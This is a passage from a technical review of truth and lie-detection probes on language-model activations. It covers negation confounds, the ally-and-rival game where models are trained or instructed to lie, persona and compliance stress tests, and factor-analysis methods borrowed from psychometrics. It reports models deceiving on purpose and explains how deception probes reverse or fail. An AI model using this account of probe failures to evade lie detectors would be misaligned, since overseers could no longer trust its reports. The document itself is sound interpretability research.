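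With a balanced set, labels can separate truth from b, but a method without labels may still find t_P instead of truth if t_P is longer than t_G. Vicidomini also ran a form of PCA on the differences between true and false statements, with both polarities mixed together. This method ignores the sign of each difference, so it needs no truth labels, and it should find whichever of t_G and t_P is longer. Its leading direction had a cosine of 0.959 with t_P and only 0.157 with t_G. Vicidomini presents this as a discovery of polarity without polarity labels, but t_P stands for the truth of the base proposition. A probe that used this direction to detect truth would give reversed answers on negated statements, even though the data were perfectly balanced.

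This is also a reason to make the two halves of a pair differ in a content word ("star" or "planet") and to treat "not" as a separate factor. Vicidomini points out that adding "not" to create the false half mixes polarity into the truth signal and shifts all later tokens by one place. Separate tests of invariance measure how t_G and t_P change with the layer and with the instructions in the prompt.

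### Checking a probe with four texts

An unlabelled method could use negation by requiring the same output when a statement is negated and its answer is flipped, as in "Cats are mammals. Yes" and "Cats are not mammals. No". A probe that follows bs breaks this rule because the two texts have opposite values of bs. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* uses the rule as a test. It fits an ordinary CCS probe to statements followed by "Yes" or "No", then measures the probe's outputs for a statement and its opposite. Each pair contains a safe claim and a harmful claim about social groups. The probe gives four outputs per pair: p(x⁺) and p(x⁻) for the safe statement with "Yes" and "No", and p(x̄⁺) and p(x̄⁻) for the harmful one.

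The first of its two metrics is polar consistency (PC):

PC = ½[(p(x⁺) − p(x̄⁻))² + (p(x⁻) − p(x̄⁺))²] · sign(Δ₁) · sign(Δ₂),

where Δ₁ = p(x⁺) − p(x̄⁺) and Δ₂ = p(x̄⁻) − p(x⁻). The squares compare texts that should get equal outputs. The signs make PC negative if the probe prefers the safe statement with one answer word and the harmful statement with the other. The ideal value is 0. The second metric is the contradiction index (CI):

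CI = p(x⁺)·p(x̄⁺) + p(x⁻)·p(x̄⁻).

It is large when the probe accepts both statements or rejects both, and its ideal value is also 0.

Anyone using PC should take the formula from the published conference version. The preprint of *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* prints the last factor as the sign of p(x̄⁻) − p(x̄⁻), which is always zero, so PC would be zero for every input. The corrected formula reproduces the worked examples in both versions. With outputs in the order given above, 0.92, 0.08, 0.11 and 0.89 give a PC of 0.001 and a CI of 0.17, while 0.74, 0.26, 0.84 and 0.46 give a PC of −0.21 and a CI of 0.74.

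Applying both metrics to probes that follow a single effect shows that even the corrected PC has problems. Suppose a probe outputs 0.9 when its effect is +1 and 0.1 when its effect is −1, and that the safe statement in a pair is affirmative and true while the harmful statement is its negation.

| The probe follows | p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | p(x̄⁺) | p(x̄⁻) | PC | CI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth (bps) | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.18 |
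| "No" going with "not" (ps) | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.18 |
| The answer without "not" (bs) | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.82 |
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 |

PC is 0 in every row. In the third row, the squares are large but both differences inside the sign functions are zero, so tiny changes in the probabilities decide the result. With p(x̄⁺) at 0.89, PC is +0.62 if p(x̄⁻) is 0.11 and −0.64 if it is 0.09. PC is therefore least stable for the error it is meant to detect. CI detects that error, but neither metric can distinguish truth from ps, because a probe that only matches "No" with "not" is perfectly consistent.

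Accuracy has to do that, but it can only do so if "not" is equally common on both sides. In the "not" dataset, one of the two main datasets, 52.8% of the harmful statements and 47.5% of the safe ones contain "not". A probe following ps would be about 53% accurate there, well below the preprint's 62.5% cutoff for its main comparison. The other main dataset, the mixed dataset, may be less balanced. Of its five example pairs in the preprint, four have the negation in the safe statement and one has it in the harmful statement, so a probe following ps could classify 80% of them correctly. The preprint also warns against relying on one metric alone.

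The study covered 16 models, from older ones with 110 million parameters to Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. In models with at least two billion parameters, 28% of the layers separated safe from harmful statements with at least 75% accuracy, compared with 1.6% in smaller models. In those layers of the larger models, the median PC was 0.055 and the median CI was 0.410. A probe with outputs of about 0.71 and 0.29 in the right places would have a CI of 0.41, so these probes tend to favor the correct answer, but without much confidence. Instruction-tuned models generally had better values than base models.

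To check that the metrics respond to negation rather than surface patterns, the researchers replaced "not" with the meaningless marker "ttt". In the larger models, this changed PC by 0.274 on average and CI by 0.322, while the "not" and mixed datasets differed by only 0.030 and 0.073. The researchers concluded that the metrics reflect real polarity in the model's knowledge.

The control shows only that an extra token in the same place is not enough. Replacing "not" removes both the word and its meaning, so a probe that had merely learned to match "No" with "not" would also lose its cue. The replacement also makes the labels unreliable. "Women are ttt suited for leadership roles" is still labelled harmful, although without "not" it reads more like its safe partner, "Women excel in leadership roles". A better control would vary the word and its meaning separately. For example, "Cats are mammals,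 not reptiles" contains "not" and is true, while "It is false that cats are mammals" reverses the claim without using "not".

The pairs also fit poorly with CCS, which assumes that exactly one of two opposed texts is true. "Single mothers are not responsible parents" and "Single mothers raise their children responsibly" can both be false as generalisations, and "Men should not show vulnerability" is a judgement about how people should behave. Every pair is labelled by whether the claim is harmful, so a probe that detects prejudice, an unpleasant tone or what people may politely assert could classify every pair correctly without any information about truth. The results show that some layers of the larger models separate harmful from safe claims, and that this separation depends on the word "not". Testing whether truth plays any part would require crossing harmfulness with truth as a fourth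 factor, using harmless falsehoods such as "Cats are reptiles" and unwelcome facts such as "Smoking causes lung cancer". This would increase the number of texts from eight to sixteen.

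## Separating truth from the answer the model is about to give

When the facts are easy, truth is confounded with the model's answer even in a perfectly balanced set of statements and answers, because the model agrees with the true half of each contrast pair. The model's answer differs from the truth when the model lies, plays a role or is mistaken, which is when a truth probe would be most useful.

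In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) pointed out this ambiguity and tested whether probes track the truth or the model's answer. They finetuned models, now several generations old, to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when "Bob" did. They then fitted probes to Alice's prompts and applied them to Bob's. In middle layers, the probes' outputs still mostly matched the correct answer. The best method, a probe trained with labels on contrast pairs, recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between truthful and untruthful contexts. Results were less predictable in later layers.

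### The ally and the rival

In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Dylan Jayabahu uses a game to separate the possible meanings of a probe's score. The system prompt states a secret bit, for example that an access flag is set to 1. The user claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the bit. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It has to answer in a code given in the prompt, such as L for 0 and K for 1, and the letters change on every trial. In this example, the four labels are:

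| Label | Meaning | Ally | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | The secret bit | 1 | 1 |
| Prescribed answer | The bit the model should report | 1 | 0 |
| Output letter | 0 if the prescribed letter comes first in the alphabet, 1 if it comes second | 0 (K) | 1 (L) |
| Answer given | The model's actual reply, translated back into a bit | Depends on the model | Depends on the model |

This probe reads the end of the prompt, before any answer, and predicts the bit itself, whereas a contrast-pair probe rates a finished text. Both probes have the same ambiguity. On ally trials, truth and the prescribed answer are always equal, which Jayabahu calls perfect aliasing. If the model makes no mistakes, the answer it gives equals both. In a plain version of the game, where the model replies with the digit, the output token matches them too. The random code removes only the output token's match.

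Now suppose a researcher fits one probe to ally trials with truth as the label and another to the same trials with the prescribed answer as the label. The activations and labels are identical, so both fits produce the same weights and give every trial the same score. On rival trials, however, the prescribed answer is the opposite of the truth. Since reversing the labels turns any AUROC into one minus itself, on those trials

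AUROC(truth) + AUROC(prescribed answer) = 1

for any model and any layer. A probe that scores 0.1 for truth scores 0.9 for the prescribed answer. The low score alone doesn't show that the model has lost or hidden the truth.

The proof doesn't settle which label a particular probe follows. If the activations contain one direction for truth and another for the prescribed answer, the two reinforce each other on trials where the prescribed answer matches the truth and oppose each other on trials where it doesn't. The polarity-sensitive direction likewise opposes the truth direction on negated statements.

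### What the probes scored

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards for true answers to allies and false answers to rivals, until it answered falsely on every rival trial tested. At the final layer, a probe fitted to ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 for truth on held-out rival trials, with a standard deviation of 0.005 across three training runs. A probe fitted to both kinds of trial, with truth as the label, scored 1.000 in all three runs. The experiments also covered other models, including some that deceived because of an instruction in the prompt:

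| Model | False answers to rivals (%) | Fitted to ally trials | Fitted to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, rewarded, three runs | 100 | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded | 100 | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, rewarded | 99.6 | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instructed | 79.7 | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded, second version | 46.5 | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, rewarded | 53.5 | 0.969 | 1.000 |

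The probes in the last two rows did not reverse. Jayabahu split the trials by the secret bit and found that each model gave every rival the same answer. Llama always reported 1 and Mistral always reported 0, so each was right about half the time by chance, which can look like partly learned deception. The proof still applies to them, and their ally-fitted probes score 0.185 and 0.031 against the prescribed answer.

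In the plain version of the game, an instructed Mistral-7B lied to every rival, yet its ally-fitted probe scored 0.970. But the model told allies the truth on only 53% of trials, so it was not following the rules. In every recorded case where a model was truthful to allies at least 98% of the time and false to rivals at least 99% of the time, the ally-fitted probe scored 0.056 or less at the final layer.

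The reversal appears late in the model, which fits what Mallen and colleagues found. In one of the Gemma runs, the ally-fitted probe scored 0.354 at layer 26 and 0.000 from layer 29 to the last layer, 42. Reading a middle layer therefore reduces the risk of reversal, but the safe range can be narrow, and its limits can't be found from ally trials alone. In the Llama model that reversed, the ally-fitted probe scored 1.000 only at layers 10 to 13 of 32.

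Flipping the sign of a reversed probe would correct its ranking of rival trials but spoil its ranking of ally trials. The probe fitted to both kinds of trial is not a flipped version of the one fitted to ally trials alone. In four reward-trained models, the two probes' final-layer directions had a cosine similarity of 0.53 to 0.59, whereas flipping would give −1.

The scores of 1.000 are weaker evidence than they look, because the prompt states the secret bit and the probe may be reading a retained copy. To test this, Jayabahu wrote prompts from which the model had to infer the bit, for example by comparing the lengths of two queues. In an instructed Gemma, the probe fitted to both kinds of trial stayed at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 by layer 24, whereas a stated bit was readable by layer 4. The delay suggests that the probe was not just reading a copied token. But this model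 lied on only 55% of rival trials, and three attempts to teach the same behaviour with rewards failed.

The comparison between the two fits is also uneven, because the probe fitted to both kinds of trial used 700 examples and the ally-fitted one used about 350. Nobody compared them using equal numbers of examples. The results show that the bit remained readable, but not how much of the improvement came from separating the labels. More ally trials alone would probably not have closed the gap, since they have the same ambiguity. Fitting to both kinds also requires labelled examples of deception, which a researcher monitoring a model that has never been caught lying may not have.

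### Frozen and refitted probes

A researcher comparing several prompts or models can refit the probe for each one or fit it once and freeze it. Jayabahu tried both on an instructed Llama-3.1-8B, using the plain version of the game and 15 wordings of the instruction to deceive rivals. Jayabahu fitted the frozen probe on the ally trials of one wording. On rival trials with the other 14 wordings, the refitted probes scored between 0.080 and 1.000, and the frozen probe scored between 0.875 and 1.000.

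The refitted and frozen probes differed most under an instruction to lie on every rival request. Both classified all the held-out ally trials correctly, but on the same rival trials the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986. Many directions can separate the ally trials, and each refit may produce one that mixes truth and the prescribed answer differently. Someone seeing only the refitted scores might conclude that the stronger instruction had made the model hide the truth.

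Differences in the model's behaviour don't explain the spread either. Two of the wordings produced almost the same rate of deception, 80.3% and 80.5%, but their refitted probes scored 0.998 and 0.080. The prompts used for fitting matter in more realistic settings too. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) compared 2,000 deception probes in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* and found that system prompt design explained 70.6% of the variance in performance, more than the choice of layer or training data did.

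Researchers should therefore score one frozen probe in every condition and report it beside the refitted ones before concluding that a representation has changed. The frozen probe is not necessarily the better measure, because it tests whether the same direction still works, while a refitted probe tests whether any linear direction does. When Jayabahu applied a probe fitted to both kinds of trial from the game with a stated bit to the game with an inferred bit, its AUROC fell as low as 0.282, while refitted probes reached 1.000.

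### Personas and obedience

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for the same kind of alias in ordinary text. They collected 8,916 answers from Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B. Each question had a correct answer from the default assistant and a false one from a persona, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. The researchers count an answer as false if it contradicts what the default assistant consistently says, and they kept only questions that the assistant answers correctly.

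In the first test, each answer followed the system prompt that had produced it. A probe could pass by recognising the persona prompt, so in a second version the researchers put both answers after the persona prompt. They also built three tests that set truth against a possible confounder:

- **Likelihood:** Worked examples reward false answers, so that the model finds the false answer more probable.
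- **Persona belief:** The prompt introduces a character who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13, but leaves the model free to disagree.
- **Compliance:** The prompt demands square brackets, and the model gets the correct answer "(13)" and the false answer "[11]" to 7 + 6. Other examples demand parentheses and swap the brackets.

They tested eight probes from earlier work, one of them in two versions, and a new one of their own. The table shows the AUROC of three earlier probes and the new one on Llama:

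| What the probe learned from | Own prompt | Shared persona prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Facts and forced-opposite questions (new) | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

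All but one of the earlier probes scored below 0.4 on the compliance test. The exception scored 0.956, but it had scored only 0.196 on answers with their own prompts, so its direction seems to be reversed. But the earlier probes' scores depend on the model. On Gemma 3, the probe in the third row scored 0.989 for compliance and beat the new probe under the shared persona prompt, 0.934 to 0.900.

Von Klinski and colleagues tested whether the drop under the shared persona prompt comes from showing the model text it would not have written. They put both answers after the ordinary assistant prompt, so the persona's answer was the one the model would not have written. Most probes did better than under the persona prompt, and the "Did you lie?" probe rose from 0.328 to 0.991. This suggests that the direction of the confounders matters more than who wrote the text. Authorship can still be confounded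 with lying if the model's own texts are mostly lies, so the training set in *Telling FIBS* (2026) includes texts the probed model did not write.

The new probe learned from true and false statements, both affirmative and negated, and from forced-opposite questions. For these, the system prompt dictates the wrong answer, for example "always answer with No" before a question about whether oxygen has the symbol O. The training data contain both "Yes" and "No" as replies, and the label for "Yes" is true. The obedient reply is false and takes more than 99% of the probability shared by the two. The researchers started from a probe on bare statements and added one change at a time:

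| Change | Own prompt | Shared persona prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare statements, read at the last token | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| Read at the end-of-turn token instead | 0.900 | 0.898 | 0.923 | 0.465 | 0.164 |
| Put the statements in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Add forced-opposite questions | 0.981 | 0.975 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

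Most of the gain on personas came from the token position. Chat format helped with likelihood and persona belief but left the persona scores roughly unchanged. Only the forced-opposite questions fixed compliance, but they set truth against both obedience and likelihood, so the ablation can't separate those two effects.

Von Klinski and colleagues acknowledge that the perfect confounder scores are unsurprising, because they designed the training data to remove these confounders. The persona scores are better evidence, since the training data contained no personas. In the forced-opposite questions, the dictated answer is always wrong, so a probe could learn to treat disobedience as truth whenever the prompt dictates an answer. The persona-belief test is evidence against this, because both of its answers follow the instructions, but questions where the dictated answer is right would test it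 directly. Other confounders probably remain. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.99 on all three confounder tests but only 0.171 under the shared persona prompt.

### When the model is wrong

Truth can also be confounded with the model's own opinion of an answer. In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) sampled correct and incorrect answers from four models to questions about mathematics and film actors. In a separate turn, each model judged whether its answer was correct. Lu fitted a direction from the average wrong answer to the average right one in one subject, then applied it to the other. Each test used only cases where the model confidently rejected a right answer or endorsed a wrong one. In all eight tests, the direction tended to rank the endorsed wrong answers above the rejected right ones, with AUROCs from 0.567 to 0.874.

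These cases are a selected subset, so the result doesn't show how often a probe would go wrong in ordinary use. The probe's purpose also matters. A lie detector should follow what the model believes, even when the model is confidently mistaken. A probe meant to catch factual errors should not, but in such cases the model's activations may not contain the truth.

In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) reports a related pattern in conversations with Qwen2.5-7B, where a frozen correctness probe's score rose both when the model repeated a wrong answer and when it switched to the right one. The probe therefore seemed to track whether the model would keep its answer. The pattern did not hold on new questions in four of the other models.

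A model's output scores can help distinguish valid from invalid conclusions even when it always prints the same answer. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked Qwen3-0.6B whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. It printed "YES" every time, although half the conclusions were invalid. A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964, while the difference between the model's output scores for "YES" and "NO" gave 0.887. In the 8B model, the figures were 0.989 and 0.980. A high AUROC for a probe therefore doesn't show that the model is concealing something, and researchers should compare the probe with the output scores as well as the printed answer.

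### Fitting and scoring a probe with several labels

The following procedure combines the remedies from these studies.

1. **Randomise the code.** Let the prompt say which letter means yes and which means no, and redraw the letters for every question. In a contrast pair, the two halves then end in letters that have no fixed meaning. Check that the letter is uncorrelated with truth and with the prescribed answer.
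2. **Include texts where truth and the prescribed answer differ.** Use instructions that dictate wrong answers and similar ones that dictate right answers. If the two labels agree on a share p of the texts, getting n disagreements takes about n/(1 − p) texts. With n = 25, that means 100 texts at 75% agreement and 500 at 95%. If the labels always agree, no number is enough.
3. **Score one frozen probe against every candidate label.** These are truth, the prescribed answer, the answer given, the output symbol and, where possible, the model's later judgement of the answer. Report the cases where two labels disagree separately, and split the model's error rate by the right answer to catch constant replies. To separate the prescribed answer from the answer given, the set must include trials where the model breaks the rules. *The Truth Was Never Gone* does not report that comparison.

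As with negated statements, a pooled score can hide the problem. If truth and the prescribed answer agree on 95% of the texts, a probe that follows only the prescribed answer will be 95% accurate at predicting truth.

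## Modelling format as a factor of its own

Scoring a probe against several labels can reveal a competing feature only if someone has thought to label it. Psychologists usually have no labels for traits such as neuroticism, because nobody knows a respondent's true level. They infer the trait from how answers to different items vary together, and they can infer a tendency to agree in the same way. Their models also apply to probe scores, and a closely related method works directly on a language model's activations.

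### A factor for agreement

Factor analysis explains the correlations among many measurements by a few unobserved variables, called factors. With a single factor, the response of person i to item j is

y_ij = τ_j + λ_j·T_i + ε_ij

Here T_i is the person's trait level, measured from the average person, τ_j is the item's average response, and ε_ij is random error. The loading λ_j is the change in the response when the trait rises by one unit. If the errors on different items are independent, two items j and k covary only through the trait:

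Cov(y_j, y_k) = λ_j·λ_k·Var(T)

A program looks for the loadings whose products come closest to the covariances in the data. The data don't include T itself, so if something besides the trait makes answers rise and fall together, a one-factor model has to absorb it into the same loadings, and the factor becomes a mixture of the trait and that other influence.

The random-intercept model adds one more variable per person. De la Fuente and Abad (2020), in *Comparing Methods for Modeling Acquiescence in Multidimensional Partially Balanced Scales*, credit this version to Maydeu-Olivares and Coffman:

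y_ij = τ_j + λ_j·T_i + A_i + ε_ij

A_i shifts all of a person's answers up or down by the same amount, so it stands for acquiescence. The model assumes that A has a loading of exactly 1 on every item, that A is uncorrelated with the trait and the errors, and that the scale contains items keyed in both directions (Aichholzer, 2015, *Controlling acquiescence bias in measurement invariance tests*). It has only one parameter more than the previous model, the variance of A, written φ.

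A little algebra shows why the keying matters. Set Var(T) to 1, and let all forward-keyed items have the loading λ_F and all reverse-keyed items the loading λ_R. The data then contain three different covariances:

- between two forward-keyed items: FF = λ_F² + φ
- between two reverse-keyed items: RR = λ_R² + φ
- between one of each: FR = λ_F·λ_R + φ

Combining them cancels φ and gives both loadings:

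(λ_F − λ_R)² = FF + RR − 2FR

λ_F + λ_R = (FF − RR)/(λ_F − λ_R)

Suppose the covariances are 5, 4.25 and 3.5. Then λ_F − λ_R is √2.25 = 1.5 and λ_F + λ_R is 0.75/1.5 = 0.5, so λ_F is 1, λ_R is −0.5 and φ is 4. The trait affects the reverse-keyed items only half as strongly as the forward-keyed ones. The balanced-scale formulas would have given misleading results in this case, but the factor model allows the loadings to differ in strength. Without reverse-keyed items, the data determine only the sum λ_F² + φ, and any division of it between trait and acquiescence fits equally well. Allowing A and T to correlate would add a fourth unknown to three equations, so the model has to assume that they don't.

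Violating the assumption of equal loadings on A does less harm. Savalei and Falk (2014), in *Recovering Substantive Factor Loadings in the Presence of Acquiescence Bias*, compared three corrections on balanced scales. One was a factor with equal loadings, as above. Another extracted the factors freely and rotated them towards an expected pattern, and the third was based on ipsatization, which removes each person's average response. The factor with equal loadings did best overall and still worked well when its assumptions were violated, while the other two worked well only when theirs were strictly met. Leaving acquiescence uncorrected also did surprisingly little harm, as long as it was weak. D'Urso, Tijmstra and colleagues (2022), in *Awareness Is Bliss*, similarly found that strong acquiescence often appeared as an extra factor in balanced scales.

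De la Fuente and Abad simulated 486 combinations of conditions, with two-thirds of the items forward-keyed, to measure how unequal acquiescence affects the random-intercept model. When acquiescence affected forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items equally, the model's typical error on the trait loadings was 0.036, against true loadings of 0.5 to 0.7. When the acquiescence loadings of the two kinds of item differed by 0.2, that error rose only to 0.048, but the error on the acquiescence loadings rose from 0.016 to 0.104, which is large for loadings that averaged 0.15 or 0.3. The model can therefore estimate the trait loadings well even when it estimates the acquiescence loadings poorly.

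### Checking that the extra factor is about format

Adding a factor to a model nearly always improves its fit, so a better fit doesn't prove that the factor is acquiescence. In *Modeling Acquiescence in Measurement Models for Two Balanced Sets of Items*, Billiet and McClendon (2000) therefore required a single style factor to underlie the answers about two unrelated concepts, each measured with its own balanced set of items. A tendency to agree regardless of content should appear in both sets.

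Billiet (2012), in *Assessing cross-cultural measurement equivalence taking differences in response style into account*, describes the main example, a Belgian survey with six items on immigrants as a threat and four on distrust of politicians. Across Dutch-speaking and French-speaking samples, the style factor added one parameter and cut the misfit (chi-square) from 431 to 193. The expected chi-square for a correct model is about 75, so some misfit remained. In a Dutch-speaking subsample, the style factor had a standardised loading of 0.18 on every item, so it explained only about 3% (0.18²) of the variance of each answer, yet leaving it out made the model fit much worse.

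Billiet then checked the style factor against evidence from outside the model. It correlated at 0.90 with the number of times a person agreed across 14 balanced items. People picking an option for its place on the response card could also produce that correlation, so he checked further. Less educated and older people scored higher on the factor, consistent with earlier research on acquiescence, and a question with answers from "decrease" to "increase" did not load on it. Among people surveyed twice, the factor correlated at 0.56 over the four years between surveys.

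The same approach partly failed on a set of questions about the welfare state. Adding a style factor again improved the fit, from 233 to 149 for five parameters, and the loadings of 0.26 were even larger than before. But three of the four concepts had only items worded in one direction. Billiet questioned whether this factor was acquiescence, and the algebra above supports that doubt, since agreement can't be distinguished from content within those concepts.

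### One method as the reference

Formats can do more than push every answer towards agreement. Psychologists study such effects by measuring several traits with several methods, for example by asking managers, their supervisors and their subordinates to rate the same three skills. The obvious model gives each trait and each method its own factor. Eid (2000) explains in *A Multitrait-Multimethod Model with Minimal Assumptions* that the data often can't determine all of this model's parameters. The data can never determine them all when the loadings are all equal, and programs may then return impossible values such as negative variances.

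Eid's solution is to choose one method as the reference and leave it without a method factor. Its measurements consist of the trait plus error. The measurement of trait t by any other method l is

Y_tl = μ_tl + λ_tl·T_t + γ_tl·M_l + E_tl

T_t is the trait as the reference method measures it, without random error. M_l is what remains of method l after a linear regression on T_t, and γ_tl is its loading. Since a regression residual is uncorrelated with its predictor, the trait and method parts of a measurement are uncorrelated by definition. The model assumes that the regressions are linear, that the errors are independent, and that each method's residuals reflect the same M_l for every trait. Eid proved that three traits and three methods are enough to determine all the parameters. Two traits and three methods are enough only if the traits correlate with each other and the method factors do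 too.

The drawback is that the results depend on which method is the reference. In data on 80 managers, the misfit was 19.5 with the managers' own ratings as the reference, 23.7 with the supervisors' and 24.7 with the subordinates', while a correct model would be expected to score about 17. None of these values is high enough to rule out a model, so fit alone can't determine which reference to use. *Level‐specific reliability coefficients from the perspective of latent state‐trait theory* points out that the choice matters because the trait factor also contains the reference method's own peculiarities. *Testing for measurement invariance and latent mean differences across methods* suggests using the method that the researcher trusts most or the one that differs most from the others.

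### From people to propositions

The main studies of truth probes, from Burns and colleagues to Schouten and Bloem, don't fit models of this kind to probe scores, so the following translation is an untested proposal.

The probe's raw score, θ·x + b, is the better starting point because factor models add effects up, and squeezing the score into the range from 0 to 1 distorts sums. For each statement, take half the difference between the raw scores of its "Yes" text and its "No" text. Rating both texts as true cancels out of this difference. The parts then correspond as follows:

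| Questionnaire | Probe |
|---|---|
| Person | Base proposition, such as "cats are mammals" |
| Item | One wording of the statement, scored by the half-difference |
| Forward-keyed item | Affirmative wording |
| Reverse-keyed item | Negated wording |
| Trait (T) | Truth of the base proposition |
| Item average (τ) | The probe's average preference for "Yes" over "No" |
| Acquiescence (A) | This proposition's own pull towards "Yes", with or without "not" |

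Mean-centring removes τ. It leaves A, which is the interaction between the answer word and a distractor such as the mention of an animal.

Say that mentioning an animal pulls the probe towards "Yes" by 2 and not mentioning one pulls it towards "No" by 2, while truth contributes only 1. Apart from error, four equally common kinds of proposition get these scores:

| Base proposition | T | A | Affirmative item (T + A) | Negated item (−T + A) |
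|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats are mammals | +1 | +2 | +3 | +1 |
| Iron is a metal | +1 | −2 | −1 | −3 |
| Cats are reptiles | −1 | +2 | +1 | +3 |
| Iron is a gas | −1 | −2 | −3 | −1 |

If a researcher writes several affirmative wordings of each proposition, every pair of items has a covariance of 5. One factor with equal loadings fits this perfectly. Its score is T + A, not T alone, although it would be natural to call the factor truth. The score is positive for both propositions about cats and negative for both about iron, so it classifies half of them correctly. Its AUROC is 0.75.

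Now suppose the researcher uses two affirmative and two negated wordings, and each item has independent error with a variance of 1. The covariance is still 5 between items of the same polarity, but it is 3 between items of opposite polarity. The best single factor, by least squares, has a loading of 1.91 on all four items. It predicts a covariance of 3.67 for every pair, so the misfit is now visible. The factor is also a worse measure of truth than before, with an AUROC of 0.5, because averaging the four items cancels T and leaves A.

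Adding the method factor fixes this. The equations for the loadings give λ_F − λ_R = √(5 + 5 − 6) = 2 and λ_F + λ_R = 0, so truth loads +1 on affirmative items and −1 on negated ones, and φ is 4. The truth factor now ranks the propositions correctly, apart from error. In the fitted model, distractors account for four-sixths of each item's variance and truth for one-sixth. These estimates use no truth labels, but someone still has to decide which end of the factor means "true".

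When format and truth are correlated, the model can fit well yet miss a probe's error. The earlier probe with score 0.6·bps + 0.8·bs, which partly ignores "not", is an example. Its affirmative items equal 1.4·b and its negated items 0.2·b, where b is the truth of the base proposition. The covariances are 1.96, 0.04 and 0.28, and the equations give loadings of 1.4 and 0.2 with φ = 0. The model fits perfectly without a method factor because the error and the truth are functions of the same variable. The only warning is the positive loading on negated items, which should be negative. Researchers should therefore check the sign and size of the loadings as well as the fit.

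With truth labels, T is observed and an ordinary regression can separate these effects, as Bürger and colleagues do for activations. The factor model is more useful when labels are missing or doubtful. Its covariance equations hold even though truth has only two values, but the usual significance tests assume normally distributed variables, so it would be safer to judge the fit on held-out propositions.

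Following Billiet and McClendon, one could ask two questions about each proposition, "Is this statement true?" and "Is this statement surprising?", with balanced wordings for each. A tendency towards "Yes" in both sets is more likely to come from the format than from a second kind of content. Eid's model suits a comparison of formats, such as bare statements, "Yes" and "No" answers, and coded letters. It needs at least two traits, so truth alone isn't enough. If bare statements are the reference and the probe responds to plausibility there, the truth factor will include plausibility, and no method factor will reveal it.

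### Contrastive eigenproblems

The closest existing method searches activations for directions along which the two halves of a pair differ more than they agree, rather than decomposing the scores of a finished probe.

In *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023) noticed that CCS answers "Yes" exactly when θ·(x⁺ − x⁻) is above zero, so only the difference between the halves of a pair affects the answer. They replaced the CCS loss with one that rewards large differences between the halves along a direction and penalises large sums. Averaged over five datasets and activations from three older models, the new loss reached 75.6% accuracy, compared with 71.1% for CCS. But they used labels to choose the balance between reward and penalty, so the gain is not a fair measure of what an unlabelled method can do.

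Schouten and Bloem collect the same quantities in two matrices. Let X⁺ have one row for the centred activation of each "Yes" text and X⁻ one row for each "No" text. The sum and difference matrices are

C = X⁺ + X⁻ and D = X⁺ − X⁻

C contains what the two halves share, and D contains what separates them. In the ideal case, where the halves differ in a single feature, every row of D points along the same line. A probe with the right weights v then gives the halves exactly opposite scores, so Cv = 0.

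The consistency loss of CCS favours directions with the second property, but many of these are useless. If the two halves score +0.1 and −0.1, their outputs are 0.525 and 0.475, which add up to 1. Scores of +3 and −3 give outputs of 0.953 and 0.047, which also add up to 1. Only the confidence loss distinguishes these cases, at 0.226 for the first and 0.002 for the second. For weights of a fixed length, scores are large when the weights point along a direction in which the activations spread widely.

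Schouten and Bloem tested whether the confidence loss does more than stop the probe from answering 0.5 to everything. They prevented that outcome by other means, fixing the length of the weights and removing all directions along which the activations don't vary. Accuracy with the consistency loss alone was still just 58% to 74% on five datasets where the full method scored 87% to 100%. With only the confidence loss, the probe's direction on film reviews had an average cosine similarity of more than 0.5 with the direction of greatest variance. The confidence loss therefore steers the probe towards prominent directions, whether they represent truth or a distractor.

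What a probe needs is a sum that is small *relative* to the spread of the activations. Schouten and Bloem express this as an eigenproblem. Stack the rows of X⁺ and X⁻ in one matrix X and solve

(DᵀD − XᵀX)v = μv

The solutions v, called eigenvectors, are directions at right angles to each other. The first has the largest possible eigenvalue μ, the next has the largest among the directions perpendicular to the first, and so on. For a direction v of length 1, multiplying out the matrices gives

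μ = −2·Σ (v·x⁺)(v·x⁻)

where the sum runs over all pairs. The eigenvalue is large and positive when the halves lie far apart on opposite sides of zero, and negative when they lie on the same side. Writing m for the midpoint of a pair along v and h for half the distance between its halves, the product (v·x⁺)(v·x⁻) is m² − h², so

μ = 2·Σ (h² − m²)

This is the balanced scale again, with contrast taking the place of content and the midpoint that of acquiescence.

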